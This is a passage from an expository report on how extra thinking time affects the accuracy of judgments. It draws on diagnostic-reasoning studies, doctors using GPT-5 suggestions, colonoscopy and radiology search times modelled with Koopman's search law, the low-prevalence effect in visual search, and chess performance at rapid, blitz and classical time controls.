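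The Saudi result is much larger than the formula predicts. The residents without messages took 58% longer, which in the worked example adds 2 or 3 points, but they scored 18 points higher. Reading time may explain part of this. If a resident needs 80 seconds to read a case, she has 16 seconds to think when she spends 96 seconds in total, and 72 when she spends 152. The repeated messages may also have made residents anxious, which would harm their thinking at any speed. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 5 to 30 points. The experimenters' later analysis suggested that the pressure did harm only when cases were not too difficult and residents had an intermediate level of expertise. That would make sense if hurrying doesn't make doctors less accurate on cases they couldn't solve anyway.

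The distinction between chosen and allotted time explains the apparent advantage of speed, but not why hurrying reduced accuracy in the Saudi experiment and not in the Canadian one. The Canadian instructions cut the time by about a quarter and the Saudi messages cut it by more than a third, but the experiments also differed in their cases, their participants and the stress they caused.

### Offering a second look

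Doctors given extra time often make little use of it. In Hamilton, Ontario, 47 medical residents diagnosed 16 written cases, taking about 97 seconds on each. The experimenters then asked them to reconsider every diagnosis carefully. The residents took an average of 17 more seconds per case and changed 8% of their diagnoses. The share of fully correct diagnoses rose from 41% to 43%.

The diagnoses the residents changed had scored only half as well as those they kept, so they had some idea of where they had gone wrong. But they did not change 82% of their completely wrong diagnoses. Half of the residents could reread the full case during the second pass, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph of the patient. Those who could reread it made more changes but were no more accurate.

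Doctors have a stronger reason to reconsider their answers in an exam. *Blink or Think* (Hess, Lipner and colleagues, 2014) analysed keystroke records from 500 residents who took an American certification exam in internal medicine. On 80 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, the residents changed 12% of their answers, and a change from wrong to right was almost twice as likely as the reverse. These changes would raise the average score by at most 4 percentage points, and by less if some replaced one wrong answer with another. In an earlier report on the same data, Graber and colleagues note that low-scoring residents did not benefit from changing their answers to hard questions.

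For *Think Twice*, Mamede and colleagues recruited 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss internal medicine exam and gave them eight hard cases. For each case, the physicians made a quick first diagnosis, had to look at the case again, and then gave a final diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four kinds of second look. A correct diagnosis earned 1 point and a partly correct one earned half a point.

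| Task during the second look | Time for first diagnosis | Added time | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a final diagnosis | 140 seconds | 79 seconds | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| List findings for the first diagnosis, then give a final one | 152 seconds | 108 seconds | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| List findings against the first diagnosis, then give a final one | 156 seconds | 117 seconds | 0.22 | 0.26 |
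| List findings for and against, then give a final one | 129 seconds | 129 seconds | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Across all four groups, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26. The physicians had spent about 75% more time by then, and the worked example gives a gain of 3 or 4 points for that much extra time, so the result is about what one would expect from time alone. The differences between the groups' gains were small enough to be due to chance, and Mamede and colleagues conclude that returning to the case is enough, without any instructions. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the overall gain, because the group without a listing task gained only 2 points. The study also had no group that could revise without getting extra time, so some of the gain may have come from the invitation to reconsider.

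### How deliberate reflection works

Mamede and Schmidt's own method, deliberate reflection, requires much more of the doctor. *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* illustrates it with a 48-year-old former smoker who suddenly became breathless while climbing the stairs. The doctor reads the case and writes down a first diagnosis, such as asthma. She lists the findings that support it, such as wheezing and attacks that pass without treatment, and then the findings against it, such as first attacks in middle age and no history of allergy. Next, she lists the findings she would expect in asthma but that are absent from the case, such as unusually long breaths out.

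She then supposes that the diagnosis of asthma is wrong, names an alternative, such as a blood clot in the lung, and makes the same lists for it. After doing this for every diagnosis she would consider, she ranks them by likelihood and chooses one.

Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, tested reflection on 42 residents in Brazil, who diagnosed 16 simple and complex cases. Reflection was more accurate than a quick diagnosis on complex cases, but not on simple ones. In a later experiment described by Mamede and Schmidt, reflection raised residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35%, which would take a resident from 35% right to about 47%. Reflection helped medical students on simple cases, but on complex ones they did worse than when they answered intuitively.

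Deliberate reflection can also correct errors that experimenters have induced. In another experiment, residents read a Wikipedia page about Legionnaires' disease or Q fever in the morning, and that afternoon they more often misdiagnosed diseases that resembled the one they had read about. When they reviewed the cases using deliberate reflection, they were as accurate as residents who had not been misled. Bias therefore causes some diagnostic errors, at least when experimenters induce it.

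Pooled results suggest that the benefit is real but modest. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) estimated the effect of guided reflection at 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average doctor to about the 65th percentile. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) looked more broadly at reasoning tools that doctors could use at work. It combined 29 studies with 2,732 participants. After removing three studies that included training with the tool, it estimated an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average doctor to the 58th percentile.

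### Whether the time or the procedure helps

According to *Think Twice*, doctors in the early trials spent 5 to 7 minutes per case on deliberate reflection but made their intuitive diagnoses as fast as they could. The benefit could therefore come from the extra time, the lists or both. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* leaves open whether residents gained because reflection reduced bias or just because it gave them more time.

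The students' lack of improvement on complex cases suggests that extra time isn't the whole explanation. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* also reports no improvement. Students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases, and when they changed it, they went from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. Those who had to come up with more alternatives didn't correct more of their errors. Reflection can lead students who don't know which findings matter to abandon a correct diagnosis as easily as a wrong one.

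Giving physicians a procedure to follow does not always make them more accurate either. In an experiment by Ilgen and colleagues, physicians who summarised the case and listed alternatives before settling on a diagnosis were no more accurate than those who trusted their first impression. To explain such failures, Mamede and Schmidt (2017) argue in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* that reflection works when doctors use it to check a diagnosis they have already made, and when it makes them examine the evidence in the case. A general instruction to be careful, like the one Norman and colleagues gave, doesn't make doctors do either.

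The four groups in *Think Twice* come closest to a direct test of whether the steps help apart from the time they add. Physicians with lists to fill in gained 2 to 5 points more than those without, but they also spent 29 to 50 seconds longer, and the differences in gain may be due to chance. A better test, which none of these trials ran, would give two groups of doctors the same six minutes with a hard case and teach the steps to only one group. The evidence best fits the idea that the steps lead a doctor to spend her time on findings she had overlooked, which helps only if she knows what they mean.

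Doctors can also acquire that knowledge beforehand. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, 91 second-year residents in Brazil compared possible diagnoses and got feedback. Some practised on diseases that cause jaundice, and others on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. A week later, the experimenters tried to bias them towards a wrong diagnosis. The practice protected them, according to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, whereas courses in general reasoning have had little or no effect on diagnosis. This supports the remedy proposed by Norman's group, even though the errors in the experiment came from bias.

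### Doctors with a language model

A language model can supply knowledge that a doctor lacks while she is working on a case. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose complex kidney cases either unaided or with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses for each case. The list included the right one 57.5% of the time with the AI and 37.2% of the time without it, a gain of 20 points with no detectable extra time. The Swiss physicians gained 4 points from nearly two extra minutes with the same text. The two studies used different cases and scoring, but the difference between their gains is large.

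Doctors in the AI group also gave an answer before they saw the suggestions. Only 25.4% of those answers included the right diagnosis, compared with 37.2% in the unaided group. The doctors in the AI group may have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise. If so, the 32-point rise within that group overstates the benefit of the suggestions, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the better estimate.

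When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, far higher than the doctors who used it. Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 1 of 69 cases.

GPT-4's effects on time and accuracy varied in earlier trials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Those with the model and the usual reference sources took 519 seconds per case and scored 76%, while those with only the reference sources took 565 seconds and scored 74%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports another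 trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. They scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

If missing knowledge limits doctors, a model's suggestions should help most where doctors know least. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports an experiment that fits this prediction. In it, 28 physicians, from recent trainees to consultant haematologists, made three attempts at each of five cases of rare blood disease. On the first attempt, the specialists did clearly better than the less experienced physicians. Scores rose on the second attempt, and the differences between levels of experience disappeared after the physicians had used the model. Scores did not rise significantly further on the third attempt.

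In an eye-tracking experiment, residents spent longer on cases that came with an incorrect suggested diagnosis than on cases with a correct one. But *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* reports no significant difference in time or confidence between the cases residents got right and those they got wrong, so neither measure would have helped a supervisor much in deciding which diagnoses to check.

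## Searching for rare faults: colonoscopy and medical images

An inspector doesn't know whether there is a fault or where it would be, whereas a doctor diagnosing a written case knows that something is wrong with the patient and has every finding on one page. Among North American women who have a screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), only three or four in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. An inspector can miss a fault simply by never looking at the right spot. More time reduces misses of this kind. The best evidence on how much comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera, because researchers have randomly assigned how long the doctor looks.

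### A law for searching

The simplest law of search comes from the mathematician B. O. Koopman, whose work underlies the planning of searches for survivors at sea. His *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956) developed methods for applying probability to detection, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the law in a few steps.

Suppose a searcher wanders at speed V over an area A and sees everything within a strip of width W along her path. In t minutes she sweeps an area of WVt, some of it more than once. Divide her path into n short pieces that lie at random relative to one another. Each piece has a chance of WVt/(nA) of passing over the target, so the chance that every piece misses it is (1 − WVt/(nA))ⁿ. For large n, this becomes exp(−WVt/A). Writing k for A/(WV), the chance that she finds the target within t minutes is

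p(t) = 1 − exp(−t/k)

Here k is the mean time, in minutes, that a searcher takes to find a fault when one is present. It increases with the area to be searched, and decreases when the searcher moves faster or takes in more at each glance. She finds 63% of faults in k minutes, 86% in 2k and 95% in 3k.

Extra search time brings diminishing returns here for a different reason than in quick laboratory decisions. A fault that is still hidden is as likely to be found in the tenth minute as in the first, but fewer faults are still hidden by then. The law assumes that nothing misleads the searcher, so under it she would find 100% of the faults given enough time. It also leaves out false alarms and faults that she looks at without recognising.

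A searcher who overlooked nothing and never covered the same ground twice would find every fault within k minutes. The U.S. Coast Guard treats this as the upper limit for an organised search and random search as the lower one. But being organised helps less when the searcher is more likely to miss what is in front of her. A searcher who makes orderly sweeps but notices a target in view only a quarter of the time finds 68% of targets with the effort that would find 63% at random. Researchers on industrial inspection use similar limits, and *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* gives the upper one.

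People searching X-rays can perform about as well as a random search. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* describes a comparison between people reading chest X-rays and a computer that scanned them at random. For the first 10 seconds, the people and the computer covered similar amounts of the image and found similar numbers of nodules (small spots that may be cancer). After that, the people covered more of the image, but this did not significantly affect how many nodules they found.

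### Colonoscopies with a set time

In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. For years, American guidelines recommended at least 6 minutes for this withdrawal. In 2024 they raised the figure to an average of 8 minutes in examinations with normal results.

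To count misses, researchers have the doctor inspect the same bowel twice. The doctor removes every growth she finds the first time, so any she finds on the second pass is one she missed. In one trial, which NEJM Clinician summarises, four highly skilled doctors each examined 50 patients. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a first pass of 3 or 6 minutes, followed by a second pass of 6 minutes. The doctors missed 48.0% of adenomas when the first pass took 3 minutes and 22.9% when it took 6.

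This difference barely appeared in the usual measure of a doctor's performance, the share of patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma. That share was 39.2% after 3 minutes and 40.6% after 6. But among patients with any adenoma found, doctors found an average of 1.4 in the 3-minute pass and 2.0 in the 6-minute pass. A doctor who finds one adenoma and misses another gets full credit on the usual measure.

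Inspecting the colon for 9 minutes instead of 6 raised the usual performance measure, the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma. In *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020), 1,027 patients were randomly assigned to a 6- or 9-minute inspection, and a timer helped doctors keep to the right speed. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1% of patients in the 6-minute group and 36.6% in the 9-minute group. Less experienced doctors improved the most, with their rate rising from 23.5% to 36.8%.

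Some of the same researchers then ran a trial in which 733 patients each had two passes, one of 6 minutes and one of 9. The Hospitalist reports that 15 doctors at 11 Chinese hospitals took part. Half the patients had the 9-minute pass first. The doctors missed 14.5% of adenomas when they began with the 9-minute pass and 36.6% when they began with the 6-minute pass.

### How well the law fits

These trials did not set out to test Koopman's law, but the miss rates they published are enough for a rough test. The measured miss rates are too low, because neither pass finds some of the growths. If a doctor inspects for a minutes and then for b minutes, and the law holds throughout, the measured share of misses is

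exp(−a/k) × (1 − exp(−b/k)) / (1 − exp(−(a + b)/k))

The measured miss rate is the share of growths that only the second pass finds, divided by the share that either pass finds. With two 6-minute passes and a measured miss rate of 22.9%, k is 4.9 minutes. The true miss rate after 6 minutes would then be about 30%.

| Trial | First pass, then second | Adenomas missed, as measured | Adenomas missed, according to the law |
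|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 6 minutes | 6 minutes, then 6 | 22.9% | used to set k at 4.9 minutes |
| 3 against 6 minutes | 3 minutes, then 6 | 48.0% | 46% |
| 6 against 9 minutes | 6 minutes, then 9 | 36.6% | used to set k at 7.6 minutes |
| 6 against 9 minutes | 9 minutes, then 6 | 14.5% | 19% |

The prediction for 3 minutes is very close, but this is partly luck. Each group in that trial had only about 105 known adenomas, so chance could have moved the 48% by 10 points in either direction.

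The Chinese trial fits the law less well. Its doctors seem to have needed longer to find the average growth, which is not surprising, since the other trial used four highly skilled doctors. But the three extra minutes also helped them more than the law predicts. Chance may explain some of the gap, since the 9-minute first passes found adenomas in only about 155 patients. The doctors also knew which pass they were doing, and may have looked more carefully when they had longer.

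The one-pass trial supports the same conclusion. With k at 5 minutes, the law predicts that lengthening the inspection from 6 to 9 minutes would raise detection from 27.1% of patients to at most 32 or 33%, but it rose to 36.6%. For the less experienced doctors, detection rose by more than 50%, although under the law 50% more time can never find more than 50% more growths. That excess is small enough to be chance. It could also mean that slowing down helps doctors search better, as well as see more.

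The law fails badly for advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal growths that are most likely to become cancer. In the Chinese trial, doctors missed 46.9% of these when they began with 6 minutes and 5.3% when they began with 9. A k that fits the 46.9% would predict 28% in the 9-minute group. But the 46.9% is itself hard to believe. *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance* cites a pooled analysis of 43 two-pass studies that put the miss rate at 26% for all adenomas but only 9% for advanced ones. Advanced growths are uncommon, so a few misses can change the percentage a lot.

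### Where longer inspection stops helping

Under the law, the share of growths found keeps rising with search time, but with k at 5 minutes it has already reached 93% after 13 minutes, so a plateau around then would not be surprising. An analysis of 1,142 patients found one. It grouped examinations by their length in minutes, excluding the time doctors spent removing growths and cleaning the bowel. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 50.4% at 6 minutes to 76.6% at 13, and did not rise after that.

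The doctors in that analysis chose how long to look, so the selection problem applies. The rise may also be less steep than reported. Over the whole range of times, each extra minute was associated with 6% higher odds of finding an adenoma. At that rate, seven more minutes would raise the detection rate from 50.4% to only about 60%. The flat stretch after 13 minutes lowers that average, but the figure for the 13th minute may still be high by chance.

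In colonoscopy records, selection usually makes longer inspection look more effective than it is, because a doctor who finds a growth has to stop and remove it, which lengthens the examination. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (Khader, Artoul and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,780 examinations in Israel whose recorded times included removals. Doctors found adenomas in 7.7% of patients in the quickest quarter of examinations and 36.5% in the slowest. The gain from an extra minute was largest at nearly 8 minutes, whereas under the search law the first minute is always the most productive.

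To avoid this, Khader and colleagues measured each doctor's pace only in examinations where she found no polyp and took no tissue. They then compared how often faster and slower doctors found adenomas across all their patients. The last column of the table gives the rates calculated from the search law, with k set to 5 minutes. The calculation assumes that 29% of patients have one adenoma each, because that percentage fits best.

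| Doctors' average inspection time | Patients with an adenoma found | According to the law |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 minutes | 14.2% | 15.0% |
| 5.6 minutes | 20.9% | 19.5% |
| 6.9 minutes | 23.0% | 21.7% |
| 8.6 minutes | 22.1% | 23.9% |

The fit is good considering that k comes from a trial with different doctors and patients, although the observed figures flatten sooner, at around 7 minutes. These figures compare different doctors, and the quickest ones may also be less careful in other ways. Only 20 of the 107 doctors met the new American standard of 8 minutes.

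An older English comparison of doctors, with 31,088 examinations, shows a weaker effect. *Longer mean colonoscopy withdrawal time is associated with increased adenoma detection* (2012) reports adenomas in 42.5% of patients for doctors who averaged less than 7 minutes and 47.1% for those who averaged 11 or more. The number of adenomas per examination rose proportionally more, from 0.77 to 0.94. The additional adenomas were mainly small or near the far end of the bowel. Doctors who took longer than 6 minutes did not find a larger number of advanced adenomas, which is another reason to doubt the Chinese result for those growths. It also means that the total number of faults found can keep rising with time after the number of serious faults found has stopped rising.

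An inspector may still be missing faults after detection plateaus. In a Japanese trial described in AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, an eye tracker sounded a high tone when doctors looked towards the edges of the screen and a low warning tone when they did not. Doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of patients with this guidance and 39.2% without it, and the number of adenomas found per patient rose by 41%. Inspection took 8.4 minutes with guidance and 8.0 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

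A single k of 5 minutes can't easily explain such a large gain, because an 8-minute inspection would then leave only 20% of growths to find. Even with k at 7.6 minutes, an unguided doctor would have to look for about 19 minutes to do as well. More likely, some growths lie where a particular doctor seldom looks. She would miss them on a second pass too, so they aren't counted in two-pass trials. The tones helped only doctors who had rarely looked at the edges, and they did not improve detection of growths of 10 mm or more.

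### Reading images at a glance and at double speed

Radiologists can learn a lot from an X-ray before they have time to search it. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, 16 radiologists and 18 medical students saw chest X-rays for a fifth or half of a second. Even at the shorter time, the radiologists classified them far better than chance, while the students were guessing. Longer viewing improved the results. In another study, cited by *What can an echocardiographer see in briefly presented stimuli?*, readers of mammograms had looked directly at 67% of the cancers within 300 milliseconds, which is too fast for random search. An expert's first impression of the whole image seems to guide her search, so her curve starts with a jump, and Koopman's law can describe only the part after it.

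It is less clear how much a physician gains from looking at an image for a few more seconds. In *The influence of viewing time on visual diagnostic accuracy: Less is more*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) showed physicians chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). In one experiment, the physicians saw each image for between 175 milliseconds and 1 second, and they recognised 78% of the abnormal X-rays and 67% of the abnormal tracings. In another, they had between 1 and 20 seconds and also gave a diagnosis, and their overall accuracy was 74% for both kinds of image. Viewing time had small effects that depended on the physician's experience. In earlier experiments with written cases, Geoff Norman, a member of the group, also found little benefit from slowing down.

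Hurrying reduced accuracy much more in a pilot study of CT scans, which consist of many images of slices through the body. Five radiologists each read 12 scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed.

The search law predicts an effect of about this size. Under the law, halving the reading time raises a miss rate of m to √m. The share of scans with a miss would therefore rise from 10% to 32% if every scan contained one major finding, or to 22% if only half did. The actual figure was 27%. However, five readers are too few to settle anything, and Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports the same objection to much of the research on reading speed.

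The two results are compatible if k grows with the area to search. A radiologist can see a good part of a chest X-ray in one glance but has to scroll through a CT scan. *Computed tomographic colonography* reports from earlier studies that quick reading does relatively little harm when there are only one or a few images, but commonly does harm when there are many. A short AI answer may be more like the X-ray, and a long program more like the scan.

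### False alarms and second looks

An inspector who keeps looking after finding the obvious faults may start to report things that are fine. The evidence for this is thin, because few studies record when in the search each false alarm came. The closest evidence comes from having a second radiologist read the same images. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* found that this generally catches more disease but also produces more false alarms. However, a second radiologist may disagree with the first for reasons other than the extra time spent looking.

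A laboratory examines the polyps that doctors remove during colonoscopy, which partly checks the doctors' findings. Many polyps turn out not to be adenomas. In the one-pass trial, doctors found polyps in 47.8% of patients when they took 6 minutes and 58.0% when they took 9. Among patients with polyps, the share who had an adenoma rose from 57% to 63%, so the extra three minutes did not just turn up more harmless growths.

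When a disease is rare, even a slight rise in the false-alarm rate matters. Suppose that 4 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and that looking longer at every mammogram catches one more of the four cases but raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%. About ten more healthy women would then have further tests. Catching the extra cancer may well be worth that, but the accuracy score would fall.

Looking again at a single image can help too. In *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents’ Diagnostic Accuracy*, Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues cite two checklist studies by Sibbald and colleagues in which doctors made better decisions after checking their first reading of a heart tracing. Tio and colleagues' own experiment is more informative about what a second look should contain. They gave 52 Dutch cardiology residents 12 cases of chest pain, each with a heart tracing and the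 patient's history, and randomly assigned whether the tracing or the history came first.

Residents who saw the tracing first spent 64 seconds on it and scored 0.49 out of 1 without the history, then 0.74 after reading it. Those who read the history first scored 0.73 before seeing the tracing, then spent 40 seconds on the tracing and finished at 0.75. The group that started with the tracing took almost half a minute longer per case, and spent that extra time on the tracing, but ended no more accurate.

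Tio and colleagues also report that residents who spent longer on the second part of a case improved more, with a correlation of 0.60. This is weaker evidence that extra time helps than it seems, because the correlation combines both groups. One group got the history second, and the history both took longer to read and raised scores, so time and improvement would be correlated even if nobody gained from reading slowly.

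### Missing more when faults are rare

The inspectors discussed so far searched for as long as they were told to. Inspectors who must decide for themselves when to stop do so differently when they rarely find anything. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies also found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

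One explanation is that people stop searching sooner. Someone who has looked at fifty clean images in a row learns to move on quickly, which causes no misses until a target appears. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that many misses of rare targets happen because the person answers before looking at the target. Under Koopman's law, a person misses 7% of targets after searching for 2.7 times k, and 30% after searching for 1.2 times k. If stopping early were the whole cause, Wolfe's participants would have cut their search time by more than half.

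Stopping the search early probably explains only part of why people miss rare targets. Rarity also makes people demand stronger evidence before they report a target, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind (1.8 standard deviations). The true average may be smaller, because small studies reported the biggest shifts. People's ability to tell targets from other items (the d′ of the laboratory studies) hardly changed. If they had mainly been stopping early, d′ should have fallen, because a person who hasn't looked at the target can't tell whether it is there.

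A minimum viewing time would help an inspector who stops too early, but it would help less if she sees the fault and dismisses it. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of images with many targets and telling people after each answer whether they were right. This also increased false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which forced delays reduced the shift.

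In the pooled results, the effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback nearly always confirms that the image was clean, so people keep learning to expect clean images. Without feedback, people who sort single items into categories can drift the other way and begin to count borderline items as faults. In search tasks, withholding feedback has sometimes removed the usual shift without causing this opposite one. People who audit AI systems seldom hear whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate how much rarity affects them.

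The effect does not appear in every experiment. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy and people made few errors anyway. In a simulated mammogram-screening task described by Caruso and colleagues, experimenters reversed the effect by exaggerating how many cancers people were missing, which made participants too ready to report cancer.

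## Chess players with more and less time

Tournament rules fix how long chess players may think, from a few minutes to hours per game, and computer programs far stronger than any human can grade every move. Researchers therefore have millions of difficult judgments made at different speeds, and good answers to check nearly all of them against. A chess player can use extra time to look another move ahead and discover something new, whereas a doctor who rereads a written case sees the same findings again. Extra time helps chess players much more clearly than it helped the doctors.

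### Pawns and rating points

Sunde and colleagues graded moves with a chess program, or engine, called Stockfish. It searched the possible continuations 24 moves deep, scored the final positions on features such as the pieces left and the safety of the king, and worked backwards on the assumption that both sides would choose their best moves. Scores are in pawns, so a player at +1.00 stands about as well as if she were one pawn ahead. The size of a mistake is the difference between the score after the best move and the score after the move the player made.

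A lost pawn matters most when the game is close. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) reports that the average result from a position worth v pawns, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, follows the curve 1/(1 + exp(−av)) almost perfectly. The constant a depends on the engine's scale. In Regan (2025), *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, a player 1.30 pawns ahead of an equally strong opponent can expect to score 75%, so a is about 0.85. On that curve, a half-pawn mistake in an even position lowers the expected score by 10 percentage points. The same mistake by a player five pawns ahead lowers it by less than 1 point.

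The Elo rating measures a chess player's skill and rises and falls with their results. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) give the expected score of a player rated D points above her opponent as 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). A 100-point advantage therefore gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point advantage gives 91%. Regan describes a player rated 1000 as a bright beginner, 1600 as a good club player, 2200 as a master and 2800 as world-championship level.

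In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) developed formulas that estimate a player's strength from the quality of her moves instead of the results of her games. Researchers can use such formulas to rate any set of moves, including all the moves from fast games.

### Grandmasters in a hurry

In 2003, Chabris and Hearst compared how the same grandmasters played in rapid and classical games. The players averaged less than 30 seconds per move in the rapid games, which came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, and about 3 minutes per move in the classical games. Chabris and Hearst generally counted a move as a blunder if an engine scored it at least 1.5 pawns below the best move. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games, as Gobet reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

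Chabris and Hearst called the decline substantial, but Gobet disagrees. Cutting thinking time to less than a sixth raised the number of blunders by only 36.5%, or fewer than two extra blunders per 1,000 moves. Gobet adds that judging whether this was a lot would require knowing how often weaker players blunder. Counting blunders also leaves out small errors, which together may lose more games at this level than blunders do.

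The blunder count also depends on the engine used to check the games. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the same rapid games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. They did not recheck the classical games, so this figure can't be compared with the 5.02 for classical play. In the rapid games of 2002 to 2007, the rate fell to 5.84. They attribute the drop mainly to practice with shorter games, since the World Chess Federation had shortened most tournament games in 2000. The later players also had higher ratings, which could explain some of the improvement.

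Regan measured the loss in rating points, which gives a better idea of its size. Play was 240 points weaker in rapid games, at about 25 seconds per move, than in classical games. In blitz, at about 5 seconds per move, it was 575 points weaker. Both figures have a margin of error of about 25 points. A loss of 240 points would make a grandmaster rated 2700 play like someone rated 2460, so a seemingly modest rise in blunders can accompany a large drop in strength.

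Garry Kasparov seemed to lose less strength under time pressure than Regan's figures would imply. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied matches in which Kasparov, then world champion, played about six strong opponents at once, which left him much less time per move. They concluded that he played only slightly worse than in tournaments, and that experts rely more on recognising familiar patterns than on calculating ahead. Gobet added four more matches and put Kasparov's median performance at 2682, roughly 120 points below world-championship level. If playing six opponents left him a sixth of his usual time, Regan's figures would imply a loss of about 240 points. However, the middle half of his results spanned more than 200 points, so the size of his loss is uncertain.

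Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) report in *Intuition in chess* that, in an older experiment by Calderwood and colleagues, masters played as well at 5 seconds per move as at 120, while ordinary club players got worse. But two grandmasters had graded the moves by eye, and Gobet notes that their grades did not separate masters from club players even in normal games. Since the grades did not reflect so large a difference in skill, they could easily have failed to reflect the effect of hurrying.

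Hurrying makes players worse but changes their ranking relatively little. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* reports that results in blitz games, which allow less than 5% of the normal time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. If other kinds of judgment work the same way, an employer could use a short timed test to find the best evaluators, even for work they should do slowly.

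### What a doubling of thinking time is worth

Regan's figures can be used to estimate how much strength a player gains each time her thinking time doubles. The time limits include a few seconds added after every move, so the calculation uses the total time available for 60 moves. This is typically 150 minutes in a classical game, 25 in a rapid game and 5 in a blitz game, or 150, 25 and 5 seconds per move. Going from 5 seconds to 25 is 2.32 doublings, since 2^2.32 ≈ 5. The gain is 575 − 240 = 335 points, or about 144 points per doubling.

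| Change in time limit | Seconds per move | Doublings | Rating points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz to rapid | 5 to 25 | 2.32 | 335 | 144 |
| Rapid to classical | 25 to 150 | 2.58 | 240 | 93 |
| Blitz to classical | 5 to 150 | 4.91 | 575 | 117 |

Against an otherwise equal opponent, an advantage of 144 points gives an expected score of 70%, and 93 points gives 63%. The 93-point figure is uncertain because classical time limits vary. The gain per doubling would be 106 points with 120 minutes for 60 moves, and 78 points with 210 minutes, as in some elite events.

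Each extra second per move adds about 17 points between blitz and rapid, but only about 2 between rapid and classical. The gain from doubling the time shrinks much more slowly. At these longer times, a doubling still adds about two-thirds as much as it did in the fastest games, whereas it would add almost nothing if players were close to a ceiling. Extra time probably keeps helping because looking further ahead keeps producing new evidence.

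The grandmasters' blunders give a second estimate. Their blunder rate fell from 6.85 to 5.02 while thinking time rose about sixfold, or 2.58 doublings, so each doubling removed about 11% of the remaining blunders. This estimate may understate the benefit of more time because it ignores small errors.

### First and final choices

Moxley and colleagues (2012) studied what players gain by thinking longer about a single position. They gave each player five minutes and compared the first move the player mentioned with their final choice. Chassy and colleagues report that better players proposed better first moves. On complex positions, players at all levels tended to improve on their first move.

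Differences in the quality of first moves accounted for 7.8% of the variation in players' skill, and differences in final moves for 15.2%. This fits the idea that stronger players benefit more from extra thought, though both shares are small. An earlier study by Gobet found 29.2% for final moves.

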